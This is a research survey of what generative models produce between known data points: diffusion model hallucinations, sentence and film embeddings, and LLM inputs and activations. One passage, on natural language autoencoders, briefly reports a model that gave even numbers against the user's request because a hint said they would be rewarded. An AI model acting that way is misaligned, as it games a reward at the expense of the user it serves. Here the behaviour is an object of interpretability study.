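Suppose that the data are single numbers in two equally common Gaussian clusters, centred at −m and +m, each with standard deviation σ. Added noise widens the clusters, so σ is large at the start of generation and shrinks as the noise comes off. (The formula for x_t also rescales the centres, which this example ignores.)

For a single cluster with centre c, the score is (c − x)/σ², which points towards the centre. With two clusters, x could have come from either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the right-hand one is

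w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mx/σ²))

The expected centre is therefore wm − (1 − w)m, which simplifies to m tanh(mx/σ²). Putting this in place of c gives the true score:

s(x) = (m tanh(mx/σ²) − x) / σ²

When m is much larger than σ, this function switches sharply at zero. For m = 1 and σ = 0.1, the score goes from −96.5 at x = −0.03 to +96.5 at x = 0.03, a distance of only 0.06, while the clusters are 2 apart. The slope at zero is (m²/σ² − 1)/σ², or 9,900 in this case, and halving σ makes it about sixteen times as steep. Early in generation, σ is larger than m and the slope is negative, so the midpoint attracts samples until σ falls below m, and then repels them.

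A network that cannot reproduce the sharp switch learns a smoother function. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that in the extreme case, a network that can only compute linear functions, the model generates a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data. For the two clusters above, its most probable output would be the midpoint, and about 38 per cent of its samples would fall between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that contains fewer than one in a million of the real data points.

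Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out a milder and more realistic case. The training set consists of two points, −1 and +1, and t now stands for the variance of the added noise. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a score that was nearly exact close to each point, but replaced the jump in the middle with a gentle straight line. The line covers the stretch between −(1 − κ√t) and 1 − κ√t, where κ is a constant that gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger. Chen solves the equation for DDIM-style generation with this score. A sample in the middle stretch at noise level t ends at

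x₀ = x_t / (1 − κ√t)

and a sample outside it ends at −1 or +1. Take κ = 2 and √t = 0.25, so that the middle stretch runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A sample at 0.6 ends at 1, but a sample at 0.2 ends at 0.4, where there are no data. If the samples at this stage are noisy copies of the two training points, about 2.3 per cent of them lie in the middle stretch. For a smoother score with κ = 1, the share is 16 per cent. Most of these samples stop nearer to one of the ends than to the midpoint, since only unusually large noise reaches the centre.

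This is compatible with the sharp borders that Lobashev and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model applies its network many times, and many moderate slopes can multiply into a very steep one. The model can therefore switch almost abruptly between categories and still produce a small share of samples that fall between them.

### Clusters, shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues tested the explanation on data whose true score they knew. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and generated 100 million samples so that rare ones would show up. Some fell between neighbouring clusters, where the true probability was practically zero. These samples became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples appeared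 in the wider gap than between 1 and 2.

The researchers also trained a model on 100,000 points from 25 clusters arranged in a square grid. The model produced samples between nearest neighbouring clusters, and still did after they rotated the grid into a diamond. If clusters of images behave the same way, a model is more likely to produce something between two breeds of dog than between a dog and a daisy.

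As a control, Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the true score of the clusters and ran the generation process again, and no in-between samples appeared. This is strong evidence that errors in the learned score caused the earlier in-between samples. Plots also showed that the network had smoothed out the jumps in the true score. Researchers cannot run the same control on photographs because nobody knows their true score.

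The next dataset contained 5,000 black-and-white pictures, each divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no shape appeared twice in the same picture. About 5 per cent of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice.

Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two grey squares, so a picture with two squares of normal colour is not a pixel average. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens inside the network. In their two-dimensional plot of activations at the network's narrowest layer, pictures with two squares formed a group between those with a square only at the top and those with one only at the bottom. This is suggestive, but the plotting method, t-SNE, can distort distances between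 groups.

The researchers then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It produced clear pictures of hands, some with missing or extra fingers. Of about 130 generated pictures they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. They used these pictures to test a detection method, so the proportion may not be typical of the model's output.

The method relies on the fact that each noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. In ordinary samples this estimate settles, while in in-between samples it keeps changing. The detection signal is the variance of the estimate over a chosen window of n steps:

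V = (1/n) Σ (x̂₀(t) − x̄₀)²

Here x̂₀(t) is the estimate at step t and x̄₀ is its average over the window. Discarding samples with a high V gave these results:

| Data | In-between samples removed | Ordinary samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

When only 5 per cent of pictures are faulty, as with the shapes, even a filter that removes 95 per cent of the faulty ones and keeps 95 per cent of the rest discards as many good pictures as faulty ones. Researchers also have to find a suitable window for each dataset.

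The unstable estimate suggests that these samples come from uncertainty about which cluster they belong to, rather than from a stable blend of the two. In the two-cluster formula, m tanh(mx/σ²) is an average over two possible origins. A sample that stops in the middle looks like a blend because that average never moved close enough to either origin.

Such errors can build up when models train on generated data. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on samples from the one before. In-between samples became more common, and by the twentieth generation the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

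### How the sampling method affects the result

In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that samples can get stuck between clusters even with the exact score. They show that a DDIM sample moves quickly towards the line between the two nearest clusters, then travels along it. Near the midpoint, the push towards either cluster is weak. For clusters at −m and +m, its strength depends on m²/σ² − 1, the same quantity that sets the slope of the score at zero. If a sample is close enough to the midpoint, sampling ends before it can move away. In DDPM, the fresh noise tends to push the sample to one side, and the score then carries it to a cluster.

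In experiments on a grid of 25 clusters, DDIM left far more samples in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did with the same trained network. Giving DDIM more steps did not eliminate the difference, but adding a few noisy steps near the end reduced the number of samples left in the gaps.

The proof describes what happens to a sample that is near the midpoint late in the process, but not how often samples get there. With the exact score, exact steps and the right starting noise, DDIM and DDPM produce the same distribution, so samples in the gaps should be as rare as they are in the data. The two explanations are compatible, because a smoothed score probably brings more samples close to the midpoint, and the sampling method affects how many stay there.

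### Another explanation for extra fingers

Every hand in the training photographs presumably had five fingers, so interpolating between finger counts would not produce six. Interpolation could explain the sixth finger only if the network interpolated between two positions for one finger and drew a finger at both, as it drew two squares. Aithal and colleagues make this comparison, but the evidence from hands is much weaker than the evidence from clusters.

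*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains extra limbs differently. In a convolutional network, the score at each pixel depends on a window around that pixel. Kamb and Ganguli found that this window shrinks during generation to less than about five pixels across. Distant parts of the picture then develop separately, and nothing in the calculation tracks the number of limbs. The result is a mosaic of small patches from different training images.

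This theory predicts individual pictures. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, and with the window size adjusted to match, its formulas accounted for about 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in a typical picture on each of four datasets. They also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, the formulas accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. The model that Aithal and colleagues trained on hands also had attention layers, so excessive locality may explain only part of its errors. No experiment described here distinguishes between the two explanations for the errors in hands.

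### Why a perfect score would only produce copies

The true score in the control experiment came from the whole distribution, but a real network learns from a finite training set. Under the exact score for that set, each training image is a separate tiny cluster. As Kamb and Ganguli explain, the closer a sample gets to one of these images, the more strongly the score pulls it in, so the final image is a copy. A diffusion model can produce new images only if it doesn't learn this score exactly.

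Chen attributes this useful failure to smoothing. With two training points in a space of many dimensions, the smoothed score spreads samples along the line between them but still pulls them onto that line from every other direction. When Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle, the generated samples formed a polygon with the training points at its corners. With eight points, the middle of each side is 7.6 per cent of the radius inside the circle. With 32 points, the distance falls to 0.5 per cent. Filling gaps this way therefore imitates the circle poorly unless there are plenty of training points.

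*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik et al., 2025) explains why smoothing the score can keep samples near a manifold. Smoothing the score amounts to averaging the logarithm of the probability density over nearby points, rather than the density itself. If one point has density 1 and its neighbour has density 10⁻²⁰, their ordinary average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms gives a density of 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to zero. Empty regions next to the manifold therefore stay nearly empty, while probability spreads along the manifold between training examples.

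The researchers tested this on 100 handwritten 4s encoded as latent vectors. With little smoothing of the score, the model reproduced a training example. With more, it generated new 4s, whereas smoothing the probability directly soon gave malformed digits. For points on a simple circle, increasing the smoothing of the score first reduced the error and then raised it. For points on a wavy circle, light smoothing preserved the waves, heavier smoothing produced a plain circle, and very heavy smoothing collapsed everything to the centre.

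*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a standard model produced 128 near-copies of training images among 1,000 samples, while three deliberately smoothed versions produced between 4 and 11. It compares each sample's distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images, and concludes that the new samples usually lie between several training images. Similar distances show that a sample isn't a copy of one image, but the sample could be equally far from the two nearest images without lying between them.

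Smoothing is also only part of the explanation. Levine and Weiss trained versions of the same network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. A version with four layers that shrink the image mostly produced copies of the photographs, the usual three layers produced fairly realistic new faces, and two produced distorted ones. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases built into its network match the data.

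Marion and Wu (2026) write in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that researchers largely understand why big models rarely copy their training images. Models start copying only after a training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and developers stop training long before then. It is much less clear what a network learns in the meantime. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty (the absence of copying) from fidelity (agreement with the true distribution). Pure noise would count as novel, so novelty alone is not evidence that a model has filled a gap correctly.

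### When filling a gap is an error

A gap in the training data can exist because almost no real images belong there, or because the dataset happens to lack an example. If a dataset has photographs of hands with the fingers spread by 10 and 20 degrees but none at 15, a model should fill that gap. A hand with two overlapping thumbs would also fill a gap, but almost no real hand looks like that. The training set alone may not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of gap, and a diffusion model that learns a smooth score function can generate images in both.

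*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) divides all possible outputs into three groups. An output is hallucinated if the true data distribution gives it almost no probability. Otherwise, it is memorised if it lies within a set distance of a training example, and generalised if it does not. Reducing the share of hallucinated outputs must therefore increase at least one of the other two shares, and it would be a poor improvement if it only increased memorisation.

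They also prove a lower limit on the probability that a model gives to a point at distance δ from a dense region of data:

p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, S is the greatest length of the score, and L is the greatest rate at which the score changes. (In the earlier discussion of GANs, L described the generator.) A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the lower limit on the probability. The actual probability can be far above this limit, so the result does not prove that sharpening the score always reduces hallucinations. But in the experiments, stronger smoothing did put more samples between clusters, and a training penalty against excessive smoothness cut hallucinations by up to about 25 per cent.

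Their test sets include pictures of playing cards and chess positions, where fixed rules decide whether an output is valid. Most images have no such rules. Farghly and colleagues argue that the correct way to fill a gap often depends on the task, especially when the data are sparse. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every case of mode interpolation is a hallucination, and cites work in which researchers deliberately guided a diffusion model to produce blends of attributes that were absent from its training data. An animal halfway between two species would be an error in a field guide illustration, but could be what the designer of an imaginary creature wants.

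## Sentences and films halfway between two known ones

A pixel can take any brightness between black and white, but each position in a sentence has to hold one particular word. A network that writes text computes a probability for every possible next word, and these probabilities shift gradually along a path between two vectors. If the network always outputs the most probable word, though, the sentence stays the same over a stretch of the path and then changes abruptly. Pictures change smoothly along a path and sentences change in steps whatever the network has learned, so neither pattern is evidence about meaning. One advantage of sentences is that a reader can often see which end of the path each part comes from.

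### Sentence autoencoders

An early attempt to generate sentences between two known ones used autoencoders, each pairing an encoder with a decoder that writes the sentence out one word at a time. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used an ordinary autoencoder to decode points between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". The results, which included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite favorite animal", contained pieces of both sentences but were not proper English.

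An ordinary autoencoder trains its decoder only on the exact vectors of the training sentences, not on the points between them. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) describes the sentences in such an autoencoder's vector space as points far apart with empty regions between them.

Bowman and colleagues filled the gaps with a variational autoencoder, the type of network that sketch-rnn later used for drawings. It encodes each sentence as a small Gaussian cloud rather than a point, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the sentence from vectors drawn at random from that cloud. As in sketch-rnn, a KL term in the training objective keeps the clouds from shrinking to points or drifting apart. The decoder is therefore trained on vectors between the centres of the clouds, and Bowman and colleagues report coherent new sentences on paths between known ones. On the four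 tests, coherence improved along with occupancy, although the occupancy came from noise added in training rather than from real sentences encoded there.

### Why fluency is weak evidence

The decoder in such a network is itself a language model. It predicts each word x_t of a sentence x from the vector z and from all the words before it:

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | x₁, z) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) × …

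A decoder can often continue a sentence grammatically from the earlier words alone. If it ignores z, it will still write a fluent sentence at every midpoint, but that sentence will be unrelated to either of the two original sentences.

Bowman and colleagues found that, without special measures, almost every training run ended with the decoder not using the vector and the KL term at zero. To counter this, they gave the KL term no weight at the start of training and raised the weight gradually. They also hid some of the preceding words from the decoder so that it had to rely on the vector.

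Even then the vector contributed little. The KL term is an upper limit on how much information the vector carries about the sentence on average. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, it was 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms), enough to choose between about seven equally likely alternatives. When the decoder could not see any of the preceding words, the figure rose to 15, enough for about three million alternatives, but the model predicted the text less well overall. Later experiments on text from novels used a decoder with 75 per cent of the preceding words hidden. Fluency therefore trades off against dependence on the vector, and a fluent midpoint counts as evidence only if something else shows that the text depends on the vector.

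Researchers still use interpolation to test sentence autoencoders. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) scores the smoothness of the sequences and prints examples. It leaves repeated sentences out of the examples, which makes them easier to read but hides how much of the path each sentence occupies.

### From running in the park to walking in the library

A more recent system, SONAR, encodes whole sentences from many languages as vectors of 1,024 numbers and can decode the vectors back into text. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used it in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* to check whether statements agree with a large body of documents, after first testing whether its midpoints make sense. The table summarises what SONAR decoded along two straight lines.

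| α | "I like to …" | "The food is … and the service is …" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | run in the park | terrible, slow |
| 0.25 | run in the park | terrible, slow |
| 0.5 | walk in the park | excellent, slow |
| 0.75 | walk in the library | excellent, quick |
| 1 | walk in the library | excellent, prompt |

In the first pair, the points at 0.25 and 0.75 give back the two original sentences. The midpoint combines whole parts of them, taking the activity from one and the place from the other, rather than finding a compromise such as jogging through a courtyard. Likewise, the second pair's midpoint describes a restaurant with the good restaurant's food and the bad restaurant's service, not a mediocre one.

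Both midpoints are sensible sentences, but one decoded sentence per point is not enough to tell a blend from uncertainty. The vector may represent a walk in the park, or it may leave the activity and the place open, so the decoder has to pick one of each. If they are open, repeated random sampling from the midpoint should sometimes produce a sentence about a run in the library.

Kersting and colleagues also tried points off the line. They started at the midpoint between two long sentences, one about a well-planned journey and one about a badly planned journey, and moved in a random direction by half the distance d between the sentences. In 1,024 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras the new point is about √(d²/4 + d²/4), or 0.71d, from each end, compared with 0.5d for the midpoint. The text decoded there mentioned a "pernicious intercontinental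 journey" and obstacle arrangements that were "consequently timeless". Kersting and colleagues count this as intermediate in meaning. It does include both the careful planning and the failure, but it is much more grammatical than coherent.

Small changes to a sentence's vector can also alter its facts while leaving its grammar mostly intact. In another test, Kersting and colleagues added slight random noise to the vector of a sentence that estimated a cost at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 million to $87 million. All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million but got the range wrong, and one gave $7,700 to $8,700. Some of the error may come from SONAR's decoder rather than the noise, but a reader who saw only the decoded sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

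### A reference that repeats the nearer end

A useful test of midpoints should give a better score to a network that can produce something between two words than to one that always outputs whichever word is closer. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) included this closer-word behaviour as a reference in a test of a small language model.

BOReFT learns codes of 64 numbers that shift an activation near the start of the model, and each code makes the model write a word. The training set had 3,072 words with definitions, and each word had its own cloud of codes, as in a variational autoencoder. For 40 pairs of these words, Agarwal and colleagues took codes 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the way from one word to the other and sampled words from the model at each point. They then measured

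Δ = ‖ average of φ(s) − [(1 − α) φ(a) + α φ(b)] ‖

where a and b are the two words, s stands for the sampled words, and φ turns a word into an embedding of its meaning. A smaller Δ means that the samples were, on average, closer to the intended in-between meaning.

The median was 0.338, about 7 per cent better than the 0.365 for the reference that only repeats the nearer word. Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time: the clouds, the reconstruction of the training words, the shared network that computes codes from meanings, and self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate an unaltered copy that is given the word's definition. They also tested every version on a game in which the program has 500 guesses to find a hidden word and is told only how similar each guess is to it.

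| Version | Median Δ | Hidden words found in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Full BOReFT | 0.338 | 14 |
| Without self-distillation | 0.355 | 9 |
| Without clouds | 0.356 | 3 |
| Reference: nearer word only | 0.365 | not applicable |
| Without the shared network | 0.382 | 5 |
| Without reconstruction | 0.396 | 7 |

Two of the reduced versions did worse than the reference even though their output had moved away from the ends, so moving away from both ends does not guarantee that the output lies between them.

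The measure averages the embeddings before comparing them, so a model that wrote "a" half the time and "b" the other half would get a perfect score of zero at the midpoint without ever producing an in-between word. A milder form of this could explain BOReFT's small advantage. At the exact midpoint, a model that wrote one word 96 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent would beat the reference by 8 per cent, slightly more than BOReFT did. Measuring each sample's distance before averaging would fix this problem.

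The guessing game gives better evidence that there are meaningful codes between those of the training words. In 15 games the hidden word was not in the training set. BOReFT found it in 8 of these games, and the next-best method found it in 3. Codes that belong to no training word can therefore produce real words with a suitable meaning. But the search covered a whole box around the training codes, so the successful codes may not have been on a line between two of them.

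### Half "Forrest Gump", half something else

A single word or short sentence leaves little room to describe a blend. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) gave a language model vectors for films and had it describe them in prose. They called the system the Embedding Language Model (ELM).

The films came from MovieLens, a collection of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users. To make a film's vector, Tennenholtz and colleagues put plot descriptions and reviews through a text encoder and averaged the results. A small network called an adapter then converted the film vector into the kind of vector the language model uses for a token. A prompt could therefore ask for a summary of a film with the converted vector in place of the title.

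For training, a larger language model received the titles and wrote texts for 24 tasks, such as summaries, reviews, sales pitches, scarier versions of the plot and comparisons of two films. ELM had to produce the same texts from the vectors alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues first trained only the adapter, then trained it together with the language model. In a toy problem where one vector meant "one" and another meant "two", training everything at once still gave the same word for both vectors after 100,000 steps, but when the adapter was trained first, the model learned the task in under 1,000.

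They then averaged the vector of "Forrest Gump" with those of other films. The midpoint with "I, Robot" produced a story about a gentle, mentally disabled man in a small South Carolina town. He finds a damaged robot in a crashed spaceship, repairs it and goes on the run with it when a government agent wants it destroyed. The midpoint with "Inglourious Basterds" produced a suspenseful, strongly anti-war thriller about a man with a low IQ who achieves great things.

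These are recognisable blends, at least for a reader who knows which films went in. The robot story also includes material from elsewhere, much as a rabbit appeared between sketch-rnn's crab and face. Its hero is called Charlie Baileygates, like the policeman in the comedy "Me, Myself & Irene", and it ends by praising the acting, special effects and music, although the film does not exist.

A hundred people rated ELM's texts on a scale from 0 to 1, but these texts were about real films that ELM had not seen in training. Summaries scored between 0.85 and 0.87 for agreement with the plot, for language and for overall quality. Sales pitches scored about 0.95, while lists of similarities and differences between two films scored only 0.37 to 0.40. In a task called "interpolation", ELM received two films' vectors separately and had to write a plot that combined them. It scored between 0.82 and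 0.85, but this measures how well it could write a blend on request, not whether it could recognise a midpoint.

### Semantic consistency

The decoded walk in the park suggests an obvious further check, which is to encode the sentence again and see how close its vector is to the midpoint. Tennenholtz and colleagues did this for films and called the measure semantic consistency:

SC(o, w) = similarity(P(o), w)

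Here w is ELM's input vector, o is its output text, and P is the encoder that made the film vectors. The scores are cosine similarities, which are 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For real films outside the training set, the scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 depending on the task.

For the midpoints with "Forrest Gump", Tennenholtz and colleagues compared ELM with GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L, which could not receive vectors. Those models instead got the two films' titles, an example of the kind of text required, and an instruction to write about an interpolation between the films. ELM's texts were much more consistent with the midpoints. The researchers do not find this surprising, since an embedding space is hard to convey to a model in words. The comparison shows that ELM's texts depend on the vector, which their fluency alone could not establish,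 but GPT-4's blends were not necessarily worse film plots.

Consistency stayed high along the whole path but tended to drop farther from both films. Tennenholtz and colleagues expected this drop, because performance should get worse away from real data, and they note that a straight line may leave the manifold. Pushing a film's vector outwards, for example to make the film funnier, generally lowered consistency too.

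High consistency at a midpoint is less impressive than it looks, because the two ends are already similar to it. If two film vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, each one's similarity to their midpoint is

√((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.7, this is 0.92, so a plain summary of "Forrest Gump" could score about 0.92 for a midpoint that is supposed to be half "I, Robot". ELM's score could count as evidence of a blend only if it beat that figure, which is the equivalent of BOReFT's nearer-word reference. The published examples suggest that ELM does more than repeat one film, but there are only two.

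Cosine similarity can also miss a reversal of meaning. Kersting and colleagues used the SONAR encoder to compare a sentence about funding that "may be available" with two altered versions. The similarity was 0.96 when "may" was changed to "may very well" and 0.98 when it was changed to "may not". Tennenholtz and colleagues used a different encoder, but with either one, a text could score 0.9 and still have important details wrong.

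Even a perfect score would show only that the text matches the vector, not that a possible film lies near the midpoint, because the encoder accepts any text, including a plot that contradicts itself. The story of the man and the robot could be filmed, but quite different stories might match the same vector equally well. It would be more convincing if ELM wrote a summary, a review and a pitch from the same midpoint in separate runs, and all three described the same film.

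The same study contains midpoints with a more definite meaning. Its vectors for users come from ratings, and the recommendation system predicts a user's rating of a film by multiplying the user's vector u by the film's vector m, number by number, and adding up the products. For the midpoint between users u and v, this gives

½(u + v) · m = ½(u · m) + ½(v · m)

If the system predicts that one user would give a horror film 5 and the other would give it 1, it predicts 3 for the midpoint between them. These midpoints pass the test of use by construction, because the system gives them in-between ratings for every film. It still isn't clear whether the 3 describes one lukewarm viewer or a couple who share an account and disagree.

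### Putting activations into words

ELM learned from texts about films whose titles were known, but nobody has a reliable set of correct descriptions to train on for the activations inside a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by training two copies of the language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. After initial training on summaries of ordinary text, the pair is rewarded for making the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original.

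Their score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery, and the trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words and not in a hidden code.

The explanations nevertheless contained many false statements about the text the model was reading. They usually got the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting true statements harmed recovery of the activation more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. These errors are direct evidence that a text can do well on a round trip and still be wrong in detail, and this applies to ELM's plots as well.

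The method can also test whether the model uses what an explanation describes. While Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, the explanation indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related rhymes in the explanation to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

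A second experiment makes it less plausible that the added vector merely made the word "mouse" more likely in the first. The model had a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit left the numbers unchanged.

All the activations in these experiments came from ordinary text. The method would presumably produce a fluent explanation for a midpoint too, as language models do when asked to define random vectors, so the explanation alone would prove little. A much better test would be to edit the explanation and see what the model does next.

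## Language-model inputs halfway between two words or two prompts

ELM needed special training to describe a film vector, but an ordinary language model can take a midpoint as input without being changed. A researcher can replace a word in a prompt with the average of two words' embeddings, and the model will answer questions about it. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers change smoothly along the path from one word to another. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the output barely changes over most of a similar path and then switches abruptly.

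### A fruit between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues wrote prompts with a gap (★ in the table) and filled it with points on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral.

| Prompt | Result on the path from apples to bananas |
|---|---|
| "Are ★ red?" | Moves smoothly from yes to no |
| "Are ★ a fruit?" | Yes throughout |
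| "The most common colour for ★ is" | Green in between, in Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and partly Gemma 2 |
| "Alice bought some ★ at the" | Continues as a normal sentence throughout |
| "Repeat the word ★" | Only words related to apples and bananas |

The first two answers are weak evidence of how the model interprets the mixture. The probability of "yes" to "red" has to fall somewhere along the path, and it falls smoothly simply because the model's output varies continuously with its input. A model that was merely unsure whether the prompt meant an apple or a banana would also accept the mixture as a fruit, since both are fruits.

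Green is more interesting because it isn't the typical colour of either apples or bananas. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. They also argue that language models give meaning to points that have none for people, so how a model interprets language is a poor stand-in for how people interpret it.

But orange is halfway between red and yellow, so the models that answered "green" were not calculating an intermediate colour. "Green" could simply be their usual answer for a vaguely specified fruit. Marro and colleagues could easily have tested this by putting the word "fruit" in the gap and asking the same question, but they don't report doing so. The last row of the table is weak evidence against this explanation. A model that read the mixture as "some fruit or other" might have repeated it as "fruit", but a model may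 also be able to copy a word without using what it knows about fruit. Alternatively, the models may have answered "green" because it suits both ends, since many apples are green and so are unripe bananas.

In a larger test, Marro and colleagues took 50 pairs of objects and asked about a property that both objects have, one that only the first has, one that only the second has, and one that neither has. They measured the steepest slope of the answer's probability along the path, divided by the full range over which the probability varied. A steady change would score 1. The average was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3. If the change follows an S-shaped logistic curve, a slope of 6.2 means that 10 to 90 per cent of it happens within about 18 per cent of the path. The average may exaggerate the steepness, because in half the questions both ends should have the same answer, and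 dividing by the small range then magnifies tiny fluctuations. Llama 2 and Phi-3, the two models that did not answer "green", had the steepest slopes, which would leave less of the path for a third answer.

In about 21 per cent of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least five percentage points outside the range between its values for the two words. If a model averaged its predictions for the two words, every probability would stay inside that range, so averaging can't explain these cases. It could still explain the other 79 per cent.

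Marro and colleagues also made in-between inputs by shortening words instead of mixing them. A language model's attention layers combine information from earlier tokens in a weighted sum, and multiplying a token's weight by a number below 1 acts like shortening its duration. When they shortened all four words in "apple apple apple apple" and asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence mentioned, its answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. This comes closer than the question about colour to testing whether the model uses the in-between input, because the count fell as the input shrank. But the intermediate answers are still whole numbers, and the model may have been responding to the total length of the quotation.

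### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues mixed activations instead of embeddings. They ran two prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each after the first layer. Call these A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced A with a point on the straight line to B, and measured how far the model's final activation moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖

F stands for all the remaining layers. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve from 0 to 1, which would be a straight line with slope 1 if the output changed at a constant rate.

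One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most likely next word is "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. As the input moved from the first prompt to the second in Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the output stayed almost the same near each end and jumped in between. The difference between the model's scores for the two next words followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a real change in prediction. For two prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight.

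Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. They tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models. In versions of OLMo saved during training, the curve started nearly straight and became sharper over time. An untrained network has the same layers and is just as continuous, so the flat stretches must come from what the model learns.

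The regions are also large. On a typical path, the output crossed only one border, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to distinctions in meaning, but their evidence mostly concerns the last word. Pairs of passages with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. After a single layer, the last token's activation probably still reflects that token much more than the rest of the passage. The earlier tokens stay as they were in the first prompt. This makes no difference for prompts that differ only in the last word, but for two unrelated passages the path ends with the second passage's last word in the context of the first. The curves also don't show the absolute size of the change, because each is scaled to end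 at 1.

### How layers sharpen a border

*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025), a follow-up study of GPT-2 Large, examines where the flat stretches come from. Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated along an arc, changing the vector's length steadily from one end to the other. The flat stretches still appeared, so they are not caused by the short midpoints that spoil straight-line interpolation in image generators.

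The border became sharper from layer to layer, and the main factor was the number of layers between the point where the researchers inserted the mixture and the point where they measured the result. A simple formula illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that each layer changes a position α on the path into

f(α) = 3α² − 2α³

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point a little towards the nearer end. A point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, after five. Many mild slopes multiply to give a steep one, as in a diffusion model.

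Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of one kind of block constant at its average over the path. Doing this to the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, while doing it to the MLPs removed the flat stretches completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive at the border to small changes in their input.

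Why training produces this pattern is less clear. According to one theory, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Layers that ignore small movements would suppress some of this interference, but they would have to remain sensitive to the features themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six newer models. They estimated directions for features such as gender by comparing activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated other activations towards these directions, keeping each activation's length fixed, until the output changed by a set amount.

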